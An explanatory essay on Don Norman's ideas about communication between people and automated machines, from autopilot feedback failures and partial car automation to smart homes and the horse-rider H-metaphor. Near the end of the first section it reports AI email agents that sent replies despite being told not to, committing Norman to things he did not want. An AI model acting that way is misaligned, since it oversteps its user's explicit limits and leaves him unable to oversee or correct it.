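# Don Norman's The Design of Future Things: how people and intelligent machines should communicate

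## Why people and smart machines fail to communicate

Don Norman is an American cognitive scientist and writer on design. He studied electrical engineering, took a doctorate in psychology and taught at the University of California, San Diego, from 1966 to 1993, according to *Don Norman Curriculum Vitae* (2024). He was also a vice president at Apple and co-founded the Nielsen Norman Group, a design consultancy. His best-known book, *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), is about ordinary objects such as taps and light switches. His views on smart machines began with his studies of automation in nuclear power plants and in commercial and military aircraft.

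*The Design of Future Things* (2007) extends that work to cars and homes. The first of its seven chapters, "Cautious Cars and Cantankerous Kitchens", is about machines that take control. The others cover the psychology of people and machines, natural interaction (Norman's name for communication through sounds, vibration and other cues that people grasp without instruction), the upkeep that machines require, the role of automation, communication with machines, and the future of everyday things. Norman's web page for the book also lists an afterword, "The Machine's Point of View", in which he rewrites his design rules as advice to machines that must cope with people. In Ergoweb's *New Book Probes the Machine* (August 2007), Norman said he was writing mainly for "everyday citizens", and also for business managers, who have authority over products but no background in ergonomics. Most of the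 examples concern cars, according to Times Higher Education's review, *The Design of Future Things* (2008).

### Automation without feedback

Norman worked out the first version of his diagnosis long before the book, in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), which he wrote for a Royal Society meeting on high-risk work and which appeared in print in 1990. He argued from three aviation incidents that the trouble was too little feedback, not the "overautomation" that many specialists then blamed for industrial accidents. In his view, automatic equipment gave its operators too little information about its state and the effects of its actions.

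In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which pulled the plane to the right. The autopilot compensated for the pull until it reached its limit. Norman writes that by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots regained control, and it was severely damaged.

The fuel leak example comes from a report that an airline captain filed with NASA in 1987. Shortly after the plane levelled off at 35,000 feet, the flight engineer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping, even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. While he was gone, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the co-pilot to switch off the autopilot. The plane started to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, the plane was about 2,000 pounds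 out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level without alerting the crew.

The remaining case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter plane crashed while landing on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had warned him that the approach was too low and got no reply. This did not alarm the first officer, because the captain, who was also the airline's president and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. In fact, the captain was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. Norman used the crash as evidence that people can lose track of a situation even when no machine comes between them.

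The information was visible in each of these cockpits. The autopilots moved the pilots' own control wheels, so anyone could have noticed a wheel turning further and further. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The flight engineer in that session had read the accident report but still missed the position of the wheel. For Norman, then, information available in the cockpit is adequate feedback only if something or someone brings it to the crew's attention.

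Norman explained the crews' problem with an idea from control theory. In a control loop, a controller compares the actual state of a system with the desired state and corrects the difference. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop. A pilot who only supervises an autopilot can be "out of the loop", no longer knowing the aircraft's current state well enough to take over. The pilot's conceptual model also becomes wrong. A conceptual model (Norman's paper uses the term "mental model") is a person's working idea of how a machine operates and what it will do next. People can update it only with information from the machine, their surroundings and their instructions. If the autopilot makes a growing correction without showing it, the pilot goes on believing that nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

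Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands the flying to the autopilot on one day and to the first officer on another. The two cases look alike to the captain, since someone or something else is flying. But a first officer who kept having to correct for a failing engine would probably remark on it, saying something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would start looking for the reason while there was still time. The autopilot of the day made the same corrections but gave no such warning.

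Norman's argument is persuasive about autopilots but a little generous to people. He had no experimental results for the comparison, though he said he planned a formal study. His Cape Cod case also shows how easily human feedback breaks down. After that crash, investigators cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during the approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. The first officer in Norman's thought experiment belongs to an experienced crew used to talking to each other, so Norman was holding machines to a standard that many real crews would fail to meet.

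Norman also explained why designers leave feedback out. An autopilot can fly the plane without it. A designer asked to automate a function is finished when the function works, and telling the operators about it looks like an extra. Feedback is also hard to add afterwards. The usual method is an alarm that sounds when one reading crosses one threshold, but Norman observed that cockpits and control rooms already had so many unreliable alarms that the alarms were themselves a problem. He wanted something closer to the way a crew talks while working, frequent enough to keep everyone informed but not so constant that it became the nagging of a back-seat driver. Any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one specific fault, such as an unusual amount of correction, but nobody knew how to make it detect and report the next anomaly, which would involve some other system.

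Norman concluded that the equipment was "not powerful enough", contrary to the complaint of overautomation. It could take over a task from people, but it could not handle every abnormal situation or discuss what it was doing, so he wanted designers to make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. Making it more intelligent was still an option in 1989, since a sufficiently clever autopilot might one day talk like a good first officer.

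### Two monologues

By 2006 Norman no longer believed that. He presented the new version of his argument in a lecture at Berkeley on 1 March 2006, *Cautious Cars, Cranky Kitchens, Demanding Devices*, while he was still working on the book. Automation was moving into cars, and he thought this was more dangerous than anything he had seen in aviation. Pilots are highly trained and usually have several minutes to respond when things go wrong, while drivers have little training, are often not paying attention, and may have only half a second.

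Norman begins with a story about driving the winding road from Palo Alto to the ocean. He is enjoying the drive when he notices his wife sitting tensely, her feet jammed against the floor. He tells her that it is all right and he knows what he is doing. Then he imagines the same drive in a car fitted with sensors. The seats straighten, the seat belts tighten, the dashboard beeps and the brakes start to come on, and he slows down at once. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who heard him tell this story, asked why he trusted his car more than his wife. Norman answered that trust had nothing to do with it. He can ask his wife what is worrying her, reassure her, or change his driving, but he can only give way to the car.

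Both the wife and the car in the story signal without words that the driver is going too fast, but the driver can discuss the warning only with the wife. Norman described communication between people and machines as "two monologues," in which each side sends the other commands and neither can question what it receives. He compared this with Socrates' complaint that a reader cannot argue with a book. Norman thought engineers were fooling themselves when they described their products as communicating with the driver.

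Norman's argument starts from what psychologists of language say about conversation. Speakers need common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and rely on. They need give and take, so that either can object or propose something else. They also need ways to repair misunderstandings, such as interrupting, asking what the other person meant, or going back to correct a sentence. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), people begin a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, in similar ways across unrelated languages. They do so less often when they know the other party is artificial, so some of the difficulty comes from people.

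Norman argued that machines had none of this, and he did not expect them to acquire it for a long time. He used chess as an example. Two friends who decide to play on a seven-by-seven board can agree on the rules and start within minutes. The best chess programs of 2006 could beat almost anyone on the normal board, but a programmer would have had to rebuild them from scratch for the smaller one. Norman concluded that if real conversation was out of reach, designers should stop trying to imitate it and instead have machines signal their state through natural interaction.

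Norman gave two different reasons for saying that people and machines could not have common ground. In the lecture he said that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense, a limit of the technology of the day that progress could remove. He went further in a draft of the book's first chapter, which Experientia's *Donald Norman on the design of future things* reproduces in part. There he called common ground between human and machine "impossible" because, even with better software, the two cannot share the same history, family upbringing or dealings with other people.

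Other researchers drew the opposite lesson from the same accidents. David Woods of Ohio State University, whom Norman described in the lecture as a friendly opponent, wanted to make machines into team players. On this view, a machine could work with people much as a colleague does if it communicated better and shared more of the crew's assumptions. Norman said the whole literature on the subject had missed the point. Woods eventually asked him, in exasperation, whether he held a "fundamental asymmetry hypothesis". Norman said that he did, and that people have a kind of knowledge nobody knows how to put into a machine.

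If Woods was right, designers should work on getting machines to explain their intentions and accept correction, but if Norman was right, much of that work would be wasted and some of it would do harm. Norman told Ergoweb that communication with machines is strained because people believe machines understand more than they do, and a machine that seems to converse could only strengthen that belief. Still, the two men were closer than their quarrel suggests. Norman retold the story of the fuel leak when he took questions at Berkeley, and although he had given up on conversation with machines, he still wanted the autopilot to give the crew the warning that a human pilot would have given.

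### Machines that can hold a conversation

Norman's chess example no longer works. Anyone can propose chess on a seven-by-seven board to a current language model, argue with it about which pieces to leave out, and have it write a program that plays the resulting game. Chats with machines now routinely include give-and-take and repair, two of Norman's three requirements. It is less clear whether they also include the third, common ground, and several research groups have tried to measure it.

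The largest body of evidence comes from Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026). *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in April and May 2026, using an automated tool that classified each conversation without showing it to the researchers. Friction arose in 49.7% of the conversations, through failures by both users and Claude. Users tried to recover in 78.7% of those cases, with mixed success that depended on their approach. Some of the friction was useful because it led to a clearer request or a better draft. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, since the team checked only ten sample conversations per category by hand. Still, users pushed back, rephrased or tried again in well over a third of all conversations, so these exchanges were more than two monologues.

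People do seem to do most of the work of establishing shared understanding, however. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied this work in logs from three collections of conversations with assistants. Language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification, and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Conversations where this work failed early were more likely to break down later. The models in those logs are old by now, but the pattern helps explain the friction in the Claude data, where most users opened with a vague, high-level goal, because a model that doesn't ask what the user means has to guess.

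Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*. Co-author Susan Brennan helped develop the theory of common ground that psychologists use. A "director" saw 12 pictures of baskets in a set order and described them by text chat to a "matcher", who had to pick them out from 16 and put them in the same order. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to invent some. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets in a new order. The 89 pairs covered every combination of human and AI (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) in the two roles.

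As the theory predicts, pairs of people settled on short names for the baskets and used about 75 fewer words each round, while still gaining 4 percentage points of accuracy per round. When a model directed and a person matched, accuracy fell by 15.3 points per round, or roughly 46 points between the first round and the last. Descriptions in these pairs shrank about as fast as those between people, but reused less of the wording from the round before. The model seems to have been abbreviating names that its partner had never agreed to. When a person directed and the model matched, accuracy stayed roughly level, and between two models it fell by 5.3 points per round.

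The researchers ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting so that it would answer quickly, although their prompt got it to write out some reasoning before each message or move. They also told it to be concise, which may have encouraged the premature shortening. A slower or newer model might do better. But Zeng and colleagues also describe a simpler study from 2026, in which pairs named abstract shapes over 50 rounds. Pairs of people improved and so did pairs of models, but mixed pairs did badly, which is close to the asymmetry Woods attributed to Norman.

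The human pairs, however, count against Norman's stronger reason. They were strangers recruited online who typed to each other for about an hour. They had no family upbringing in common, and they built the common ground they needed as they went along. They were all fluent English speakers living in the United States, so they shared a good deal of culture from the start, but a language model trained on the writing of that culture starts with much of it too. The model lacked the habit of checking that a partner had accepted a name before relying on it. That gap is narrower than a missing childhood, and engineers could conceivably close it, which leaves more room for Woods's programme than Norman allowed in 2006.

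Norman's own language has moved in that direction. In 2024 he still told listeners of Product Powwow's *Human(ity) Centred AI* that AI "has no understanding". In a more recent interview, Imminent's *Imagination Power*, he said of AI systems that "they will be collaborators", a word he would not have used for them in 2006. He still says in that interview that they think, perceive and behave differently from people, but he now treats the difference as a reason to work with them. In a July 2026 essay, *Beyond Human Categories*, he suggests treating AI as one node in a system of "distributed cognition", meaning thinking spread across people, tools and records. He also warns that AI tries so hard to please that it will make things up.

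In the same essay, Norman describes an incident that could have gone into his 1989 paper. He set up a group of AI agents to sort his email and draft replies, and told them not to send anything. They sent the replies anyway, some of which committed him to things he did not want to do. He found out only because puzzled friends told him the messages did not sound like him, and he then shut the agents down. Although the agents could read and write English well, Norman was as far out of the loop as the crew of the China Airlines 747.

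## Deciding how much to automate in cars and homes

Norman did not expect drivers ever to discuss a problem with their cars, so he wanted designers to decide in advance what the driver does and what the car does. In *There's an Automobile in HCI's Future* (2005), a column for specialists in human-computer interaction (HCI), he gave his rule of thumb: "Either have no automation or full automation." At Berkeley the next year, he said a machine should do a job so well that nobody has to think about it, or leave the job alone. He thought the danger lay in partial automation, where a machine does part of a task, or all of it some of the time, and relies on a person for the rest.

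The problem with partial automation, in Norman's account, is that it handles the easy driving on an open road and then shuts off, usually without warning, when conditions become difficult. Making it more reliable does not help, as he explained in *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), a keynote at a symposium on automated vehicles. After hundreds of hours without a failure, people supervising the machine stop expecting one. Their attention wanders, their driving skills fade from lack of use, and they are surprised when a failure happens. Lisanne Bainbridge had described a related problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation": the more of a job engineers automate, the more skilled and practised its operators need to be.

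Drivers lack the training and time that often save pilots from such surprises. Many pilots practise in a simulator every six months, while drivers seldom train again after their licence test. In the keynote, Norman says drivers have one or two seconds to react. A car at 60 mph covers 88 feet a second (Norman rounds this to 90), so a driver who takes two seconds to look up from a phone has travelled 176 feet, about a dozen car lengths, before doing anything.

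### Cars that do part of the driving

Norman's first example at Berkeley was adaptive cruise control. It holds a set speed on an empty road, and when its radar or laser detects a vehicle ahead, it slows the car to keep a gap measured in seconds. A friend he called Jim had been using it for some time on a crowded highway near San Diego, and the car had slowed to match the traffic. Jim moved into the right-hand lane and took his exit. The ramp ahead was empty, so the car accelerated to the highway speed he had set earlier.

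Norman told this story to engineers from several car companies. They first blamed Jim for not switching the system off. Norman replied that people forget, and that the dashboards of the time gave them little help because the indicator light showed only that cruise control was armed, not whether it was controlling the speed. The engineers then proposed using the car's navigation system to recognise exits, which might well have saved Jim. Norman objected that navigation systems do not always detect when a car is on an exit, and that the next surprise would be something else nobody had planned for.

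Honda's engineers had thought harder about the driver's attention. Norman described their lane-keeping system as steering a drifting car back into its lane with only 80% of the force required, so the driver had to supply the rest. The system also checked whether the driver was turning the wheel, beeped if not, and switched itself off if the driver still did nothing. Norman thought Honda was afraid that drivers would stop paying attention if the car always rescued them. But the precaution is worst for a driver who has fallen asleep, who loses the system's help at the most dangerous moment. Toyota engineers told Norman that he was being silly, because lane keeping made driving much more relaxing, but he doubted that drivers should be relaxed.

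Porsche's stability control counteracts skids, which annoys skilled drivers who want to slide through a bend, so Porsche let them turn it off. According to Norman, the system kept monitoring the driver anyway and came back on after sudden braking, with no indication. The driver could then expect the car to slide just when the system was about to correct the skid.

Yet in the same lecture Norman listed stability control as good full automation, along with fuel injection and anti-skid brakes. A distinction he drew for Ergoweb in 2007 helps explain this. Such systems automate only part of the car, but they automate that component fully, which he found acceptable. With anti-skid brakes, the driver presses the pedal and the system releases and reapplies the brakes faster than a foot could, to stop the wheels locking. Nobody has to supervise it or be ready to take over. Adaptive cruise control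 does have to be supervised, because its makers did not intend it for emergencies, and Norman feared that drivers would come to rely on it anyway.

However, the distinction depends on how a designer defines the component. Keeping a gap to the car ahead could also count as a component, and adaptive cruise control automates it completely. The difference is that the driver still has to notice when keeping a gap is no longer the right thing to do. Norman himself did not draw the line consistently. In the 2014 keynote he described the US road safety agency NHTSA's levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 4 (a car that needs no driver for an entire trip), and said the difficulties arose at levels 1, 2 and 3. NHTSA's examples of level 1 included electronic stability control.

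### Two smart homes

For homes, Norman compared the work of two former students who had taken opposite approaches. One of them, Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in a converted 1905 schoolhouse with nearly five miles of cable for its sensors. As Mozer explained in *The Neural Network House* (1998), few people want to program a home, so he built a system that learned from what its occupants did. It controlled the heating, hot water, lighting and ventilation, and used neural networks to predict events such as someone entering a room in the next few seconds.

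The system weighed comfort against energy by expressing both in dollars. It sought settings that minimised the long-run average of d + e, where e is the cost of gas and electricity and d is the cost of the occupant's discomfort. It couldn't measure discomfort directly, so it inferred it from manual overrides. The first time someone entered a room, it left the light off. If the person switched the light on, the system learned that darkness cost more than electricity, and on the next visit it used the lowest light setting. Each time the person turned the light up, the system chose a brighter setting for the following visit, reaching an acceptable level in three or four visits. Occasionally it also "tested" the occupant with a dimmer light than usual. If nobody objected, it eventually adopted the lower setting.

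The occupant could override a setting and the system could change one, but neither could get an explanation from the other. This is close to what Norman meant by two monologues. If someone put up with a dim room because they were tired, the system counted that as satisfaction with the lighting.

Mozer told Norman that when he worked late, he would remember that the house was expecting him and already turning on the heat, and feel he should go home. Norman thought this was fine for Mozer, who lived alone and could write up every irritation in a research paper, but not for the rest of us. He also doubted that the system could cope with several occupants. Norman retells the story in the book, according to the reader's blog Jeannette's Ponderings (2011), where Mozer calls the house "adaptive", not intelligent. Mozer's heating controller did achieve a lower combined cost than three alternatives,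 but only in simulations based on real occupancy data.

The other former student, Abigail Sellen, worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Her group argued that people already make their homes intelligent, for instance by leaving a note where the right person will see it. *Homes that make us smart* (Taylor, Harper and colleagues, 2006) describes HomeNote, a tablet computer in a wall-mounted frame with its own phone number. Family members could text messages to it or write on its screen with a stylus. The group put five devices in households for a month or more. In one home, a daughter used HomeNote to ask for a lift home from her hospital shifts. The family found this more polite than a phone call because the message appeared in the background and named neither parent.

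Norman gave a similar example at Berkeley. A father texts the family's HomeNote board to ask for a lift from the station, and whoever decides to go writes that on the message so that three people don't all go. Norman liked HomeNote because it lets the family decide who goes, instead of consulting their calendars or working out who is free.

The comparison is a little unfair to Mozer. HomeNote carries messages and doesn't control heating, and Norman's own example of good automation in heating was a thermostat that nobody has to think about. He also praised the group's fridge magnets, which would glow on a chosen day to highlight a reminder, but Taylor and colleagues had tried these only as paper prototypes, with five households. The group was also willing to automate. It had built a "Whereabouts Clock", not yet tested in a home, that used mobile phone masts to show on a kitchen display whether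 each family member was at home, work or school. The clock would collect this information automatically, but the family would still decide whether to start dinner without someone.

### Servants of our machines

Even a machine that does its job without help needs upkeep. Norman told Ergoweb that he had this in mind when he called one chapter of the book "Servants of Our Machines". He imagined a home with 50 or 100 devices that each need attention only once a year, so that someone would have to deal with one of them every four to seven days. A fault in his own television had just taken two days to fix. At Berkeley he complained that his coffee machine periodically required him to empty the grounds, add beans or remove the limescale. He compared this to Thoreau's complaint that farmers were driven by their tools and animals.

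Norman admitted that he had no answer to the upkeep that automated devices need. Devices that need no attention would be ideal but are hard to make, so he suggested that households might hire a crew to come once a month and update, oil and check everything. His all-or-nothing rule doesn't account for this upkeep, so a designer who follows it and fully automates a small chore may leave the owner with more work than the chore itself.

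### From all or nothing to collaboration

The rule also conflicts with Norman's other advice. In the 2005 column he wrote that when a car must either brake or accelerate out of danger, even giving the driver the relevant information doesn't solve the problem, because there isn't enough time. By the end of the Berkeley lecture, however, he wanted machines to keep people aware of what the machines were doing and how close they were to their limits, which is useful mainly when a person shares the task. An audience member noticed this and asked whether he was really proposing better notice of uncertainty for the cases in between, and Norman agreed. He said that automation was nice when it worked, and that he wanted people to benefit from it without being caught out when it stopped working. In the abstract of a 2007 keynote, Norman rejected "partial solutions" and, in the same sentence, called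 for technology that augments people's abilities "in a symbiotic fashion".

By 2014 Norman had a slogan, "Collaboration, not Supervision". In *The Human Side of Automation* he complained that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. He proposed instead that the driver decide where to go, where to turn and how fast to travel, while the car works out how much to steer, brake and accelerate. He argued that a driver who keeps making decisions stays in the loop. His model was a rescue-robot control system whose developers had concentrated on teamwork between people and machines. The researchers he credited included David Woods, whose team-player approach he had dismissed at Berkeley.

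The two positions are compatible if full automation is the goal and collaboration is a way to manage until it arrives. Norman presented them that way in the keynote, where he called himself a fan of the completely automated car. But he described no trial of collaboration in a car, and a driver who has no turn to choose for half an hour on a highway can daydream as easily as someone supervising an autopilot. The driver also learns little about the truck ahead by choosing a route and a speed.

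### Take-over times and crash rates

Experiments support Norman's worry about time, although the results vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. People in a simulator travelled at 70 mph in ordinary motorway conditions and were asked to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017), and were slower if they had been busy with another task. At 70 mph, a car travels about half a mile during the slowest of these responses.

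The drivers had no reason to hurry, so the longest times are weak evidence of how people react to danger. But in other ways the test was easy. The requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so nobody had time to become as inattentive as a driver who has been on the highway for an hour. The drivers also knew when to act, whereas Jim had to notice that something was wrong.

Norman, Steve Casner of NASA and Ed Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego, discussed that harder situation in *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (2016), warning that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. In his summary of the paper, Norman writes that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice an anomaly and work out what is happening. A car at 60 mph covers 880 feet in that time. He therefore calls the legal requirement that drivers be ready to take over "very misguided". Drivers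 also get little practice at emergencies because serious crashes are rare. In 2014, the United States had roughly one death for every 100 million vehicle miles, which still added up to more than 33,000 deaths.

The paper also wrongly described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a struggle between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown so low and slowly that the plane could not clear the trees. Norman apologised for repeating rumours without rereading the accident report. He was right that his argument did not depend on this example, but much of his case against partial automation rests on stories, several of which he told from memory.

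Casner and Hutchins later proposed minimum training standards for drivers of partly automated cars, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *New Paper Explores Why We Should Train Drivers* (2019). Training would address one of Norman's two complaints about drivers, but it would not give them more time to react.

Many drivers supervise partially automated cars badly on real roads. The Autopian, a car website, describes two studies. Drivers in the Volvo study were distracted 30% of the time. Drivers in the Tesla study received almost 4,000 warnings to pay attention over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. These figures support Norman's view that people make poor supervisors. They can't show that partial automation is more dangerous than driving by hand, because they measure attention rather than crashes and people also look at their phones in ordinary cars.

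There is much better evidence on full automation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers. The taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate for human drivers as 4.06 per million miles.

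The advantage varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, there were 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo reports a similar figure, 82%, from its own data on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. At the national rate for 2014, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance, so it is too early for firm conclusions about fatal crashes. Quartz (2026) also notes that the taxis drive only on urban roads that have been mapped beforehand.

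These results bear on an older disagreement about whether to keep a driver. Nadine Sarter, a researcher on automation, told the podcast 99% Invisible that a car still needs someone who can intervene. Chris Urmson of Google's self-driving car project wanted to remove the steering wheel, because its presence implies that the person behind it should do something. So far the crash record supports Urmson's position and the "full" half of Norman's rule. But Waymo's cars have also driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Smart Cities Dive, and an attentive driver could have prevented some of that. The IIHS study compared driverless cars with human drivers, so we can't use it to judge how dangerous partial automation is.

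In 2007 Norman told Ergoweb that fully automated vehicles would come "maybe in one hundred years". By 2015 he was writing articles with titles such as "Ready or not, the fully autonomous car is coming", and within 19 years of his forecast driverless taxis were operating in several American cities. But he had pictured all everyday driving becoming automatic, with people who loved to drive going to special places for it, as people now do to ride horses. That is still a long way off. All the driverless miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026 come to less than a hundredth of one percent of the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive in a year.

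## Sharing control as a rider does with a horse

Norman found an example of collaboration without conversation in horse riding. In the draft chapter that Experientia reproduces, he suggests dealing with intelligent machines somewhat as people deal with animals, which understand situations differently and have different abilities. The person and the machine should each sometimes give way to the other. According to a reader's blog post, Learnlets' *Norman's Design of Future Things* (2013), he explains this in the finished book with a horse and rider, and distinguishes "loose-rein" from "close-rein" control.

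A horse and its rider share no language or upbringing, but they communicate through constant physical contact. The rider feels the horse hesitate or turn, and the horse feels the rider's hands, legs and weight. Touch alone is not enough for sharing control, however. The car in Norman's Berkeley story also used touch, through its seat belts and brakes, but Norman could respond only by slowing down. A rider who feels a horse hesitate can press on, and the horse can then go along or resist harder.

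### The H-metaphor

The idea came from Flemisch, Adams and colleagues at NASA and the University of Munich. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (2003) proposed the horse as a model for automated vehicles, much as the office desktop was for personal computers. They were partly answering Norman, since they quote his 1990 call for automation with "the proper form of human communication". His book then made their idea more widely known, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink note in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (2022).

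Flemisch and colleagues begin with a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to cross a crowded, unfamiliar park. The cyclist keeps stopping because it is hard to steer and read a map at the same time. A policeman on horseback gets through easily while looking around him, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself. He can feel what the horse is doing through the saddle and reins. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down, look for a clear path and try to get his attention.

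Riders give directions through the reins, leg pressure, shifts of weight and a few spoken commands. The horse answers mainly with its body, and also by moving its ears or snorting. On a tight rein, as in dressage, the rider controls the details. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own way while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. The rider still holds the reins and can correct the horse or tighten the reins at any moment. Tight and loose rein may therefore be the ends of a range, with many degrees of control in between.

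For a vehicle, the researchers suggested starting with a motorised joystick that both the driver and the automation could push, so that the driver would feel what the automation was doing. They contrasted this with the spring-loaded sticks in some Airbus planes, which let pilots feel only their own inputs. The driver could take the lead from the vehicle by gripping the new stick firmly. The researchers left open whether the two should ever contribute equally, or whether control should tip to one side like a seesaw. A pilot holding such a stick on the China Airlines 747 might have felt the autopilot's correction growing.

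Suppose a car is on a loose rein in a town street and the driver is checking the route when a parked van blocks the lane ahead. The car detects the van but can't tell whether it is about to move, or whether the oncoming lane will stay clear. The car slows early, and the stick moves back. The driver feels this, looks up and sees a gap in the traffic. Gripping the stick firmly puts the car on a tight rein, and the driver steers around the van. The stick pushes back a little if the car gets too close to the van, but the driver can overrule it. Once the lane is clear, the driver relaxes their grip and the car takes over most of the steering again.

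If the driver had not reacted, the car would have stopped behind the van, because Flemisch and colleagues wanted a vehicle to seek safety when it receives no directions. Honda's lane-keeping system, by contrast, switched itself off after the driver ignored its beeps.

But the example works only because the car can detect its own uncertainty. Jim's cruise control detected an empty exit ramp and accelerated. A horse-like car with the same sensors would have detected no problem either. At best, Jim would have felt the pedal move under his foot and realised sooner what was happening.

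### Where the comparison fails

Flemisch and colleagues were cautious about their idea. They pointed out that horses make mistakes, that riding takes a lot of training, and that riders must stay alert even when a ride seems routine. They did not want to copy a horse, build a temperamental vehicle, or have vehicles regularly travel without a human operator. They also thought it was too early to expect engineers to build anything as capable as a horse, and warned that a vehicle below some minimum of intelligence and reliability might go lame or buck.

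The need for training is awkward for Norman because his case against automated cars rests partly on drivers being "ill-trained operators", as he put it in a conference abstract, and his book concedes that riding gracefully "requires considerable skill". Driving a horse and cart may be a better precedent. According to Flemisch and colleagues, many people who use carts for everyday work learn through informal instruction and trial and error. Cart drivers also don't touch the horse and direct it mainly through the reins, which is closer to using a joystick.

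A deeper difference between a horse and a car is that the horse avoids harm for its own sake. It doesn't want to run into a tree, which protects the rider even in situations it wasn't trained for. Flemisch and colleagues wanted the vehicle to weigh threats to "its well-being, and presumably the well-being of any occupants" against the driver's wishes. But a car has no well-being to protect, so its designers have to define what counts as a threat, and Norman's main complaint is that designers can't foresee everything. However, a frightened horse may bolt with its rider, and engineers don't need to reproduce that behavior.

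Horses and riders also get to know each other. A horse handled inconsistently becomes tense and may start to ignore its rider, while clear, consistent signals build trust. Training gives them a small shared vocabulary, a modest form of common ground that they build by working together, as the human pairs did in the basket experiment. Flemisch and colleagues thought that engineers might have to get direct physical control working first, in which case the first horse-like vehicles would lack this kind of relationship with their drivers.

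A rider can also loosen the reins too much. The Learnlets post recalls a man in an Irish pub who missed the days when "the horse knew the way home". A rider who falls asleep on the way home is relying on full automation, and he isn't sharing control even if the reins are within reach.

### Testing the loose rein

NASA, the German Aerospace Center and the Technical University of Munich built working prototypes based on the metaphor, which they called H-Mode. *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008) describes a driving simulator experiment in which five men and five women, aged 18 to 59, used a motorised joystick to drive along a winding two-way road 3.5 km long, with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

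Each person drove in four modes. In manual mode they had no help. On a tight rein, the stick pushed gently to keep the car in its lane and resisted slightly if they exceeded the speed limit. On a loose rein, the forces were much stronger, and the drivers only had to add a little force in curves or to accelerate. In the fully automated mode, they could take their hands off the stick. In some runs they also did a visual search task on a screen to their lower right.

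Drivers had more attention to spare with more automation. They completed an average of 6.6 search tasks when driving manually and 35.2 in the fully automated mode. They also reported less effort, and the car held its lane more precisely. With the loose rein, one driver had particular trouble with how much authority the automation had, which raised the group's average frustration score.

At the end of each person's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded for the driver to take over. The five drivers who were in the fully automated mode at the time all left the road. The other five, who were on a loose rein, all stayed on the road, although some briefly crossed into the opposite lane.

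The researchers called these results preliminary and advised caution. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the mode had made no difference and five of the ten were going to leave the road anyway, there was a 1 in 252 chance that they would be exactly the five in the fully automated mode. The experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. These drivers were new to the system and drove only briefly at low speed, so they had little chance to become as complacent as someone who has used it every day for a year. And on a real road, a driver who crossed into the opposite lane might have hit an oncoming car.

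The results also support a more favorable view of Honda's lane keeping, which supplies 80% of the steering force. In the Berkeley lecture, Norman called this "cautious automation" and placed it among the in-between levels that cause trouble. Flemisch and colleagues cite the same kind of system as an early example of cooperative control, because a driver who has to supply the missing 20% stays in the loop. The loose-rein drivers in their experiment were in much the same position, which probably saved them.

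### Sharing or taking turns

A horse and rider share control, as a person and a machine do when they work on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they take turns. Sheridan and Verplank drew this distinction in 1978, but people often blur it. De Winter and colleagues cite a remark by Norman, published in 2021, that many systems described as shared control are really traded control, since the person only monitors while the machine does the work. Adaptive cruise control is one of these. A driver who uses it with a lane-keeping system that pushes on the steering wheel trades control of the speed and shares control of the steering.

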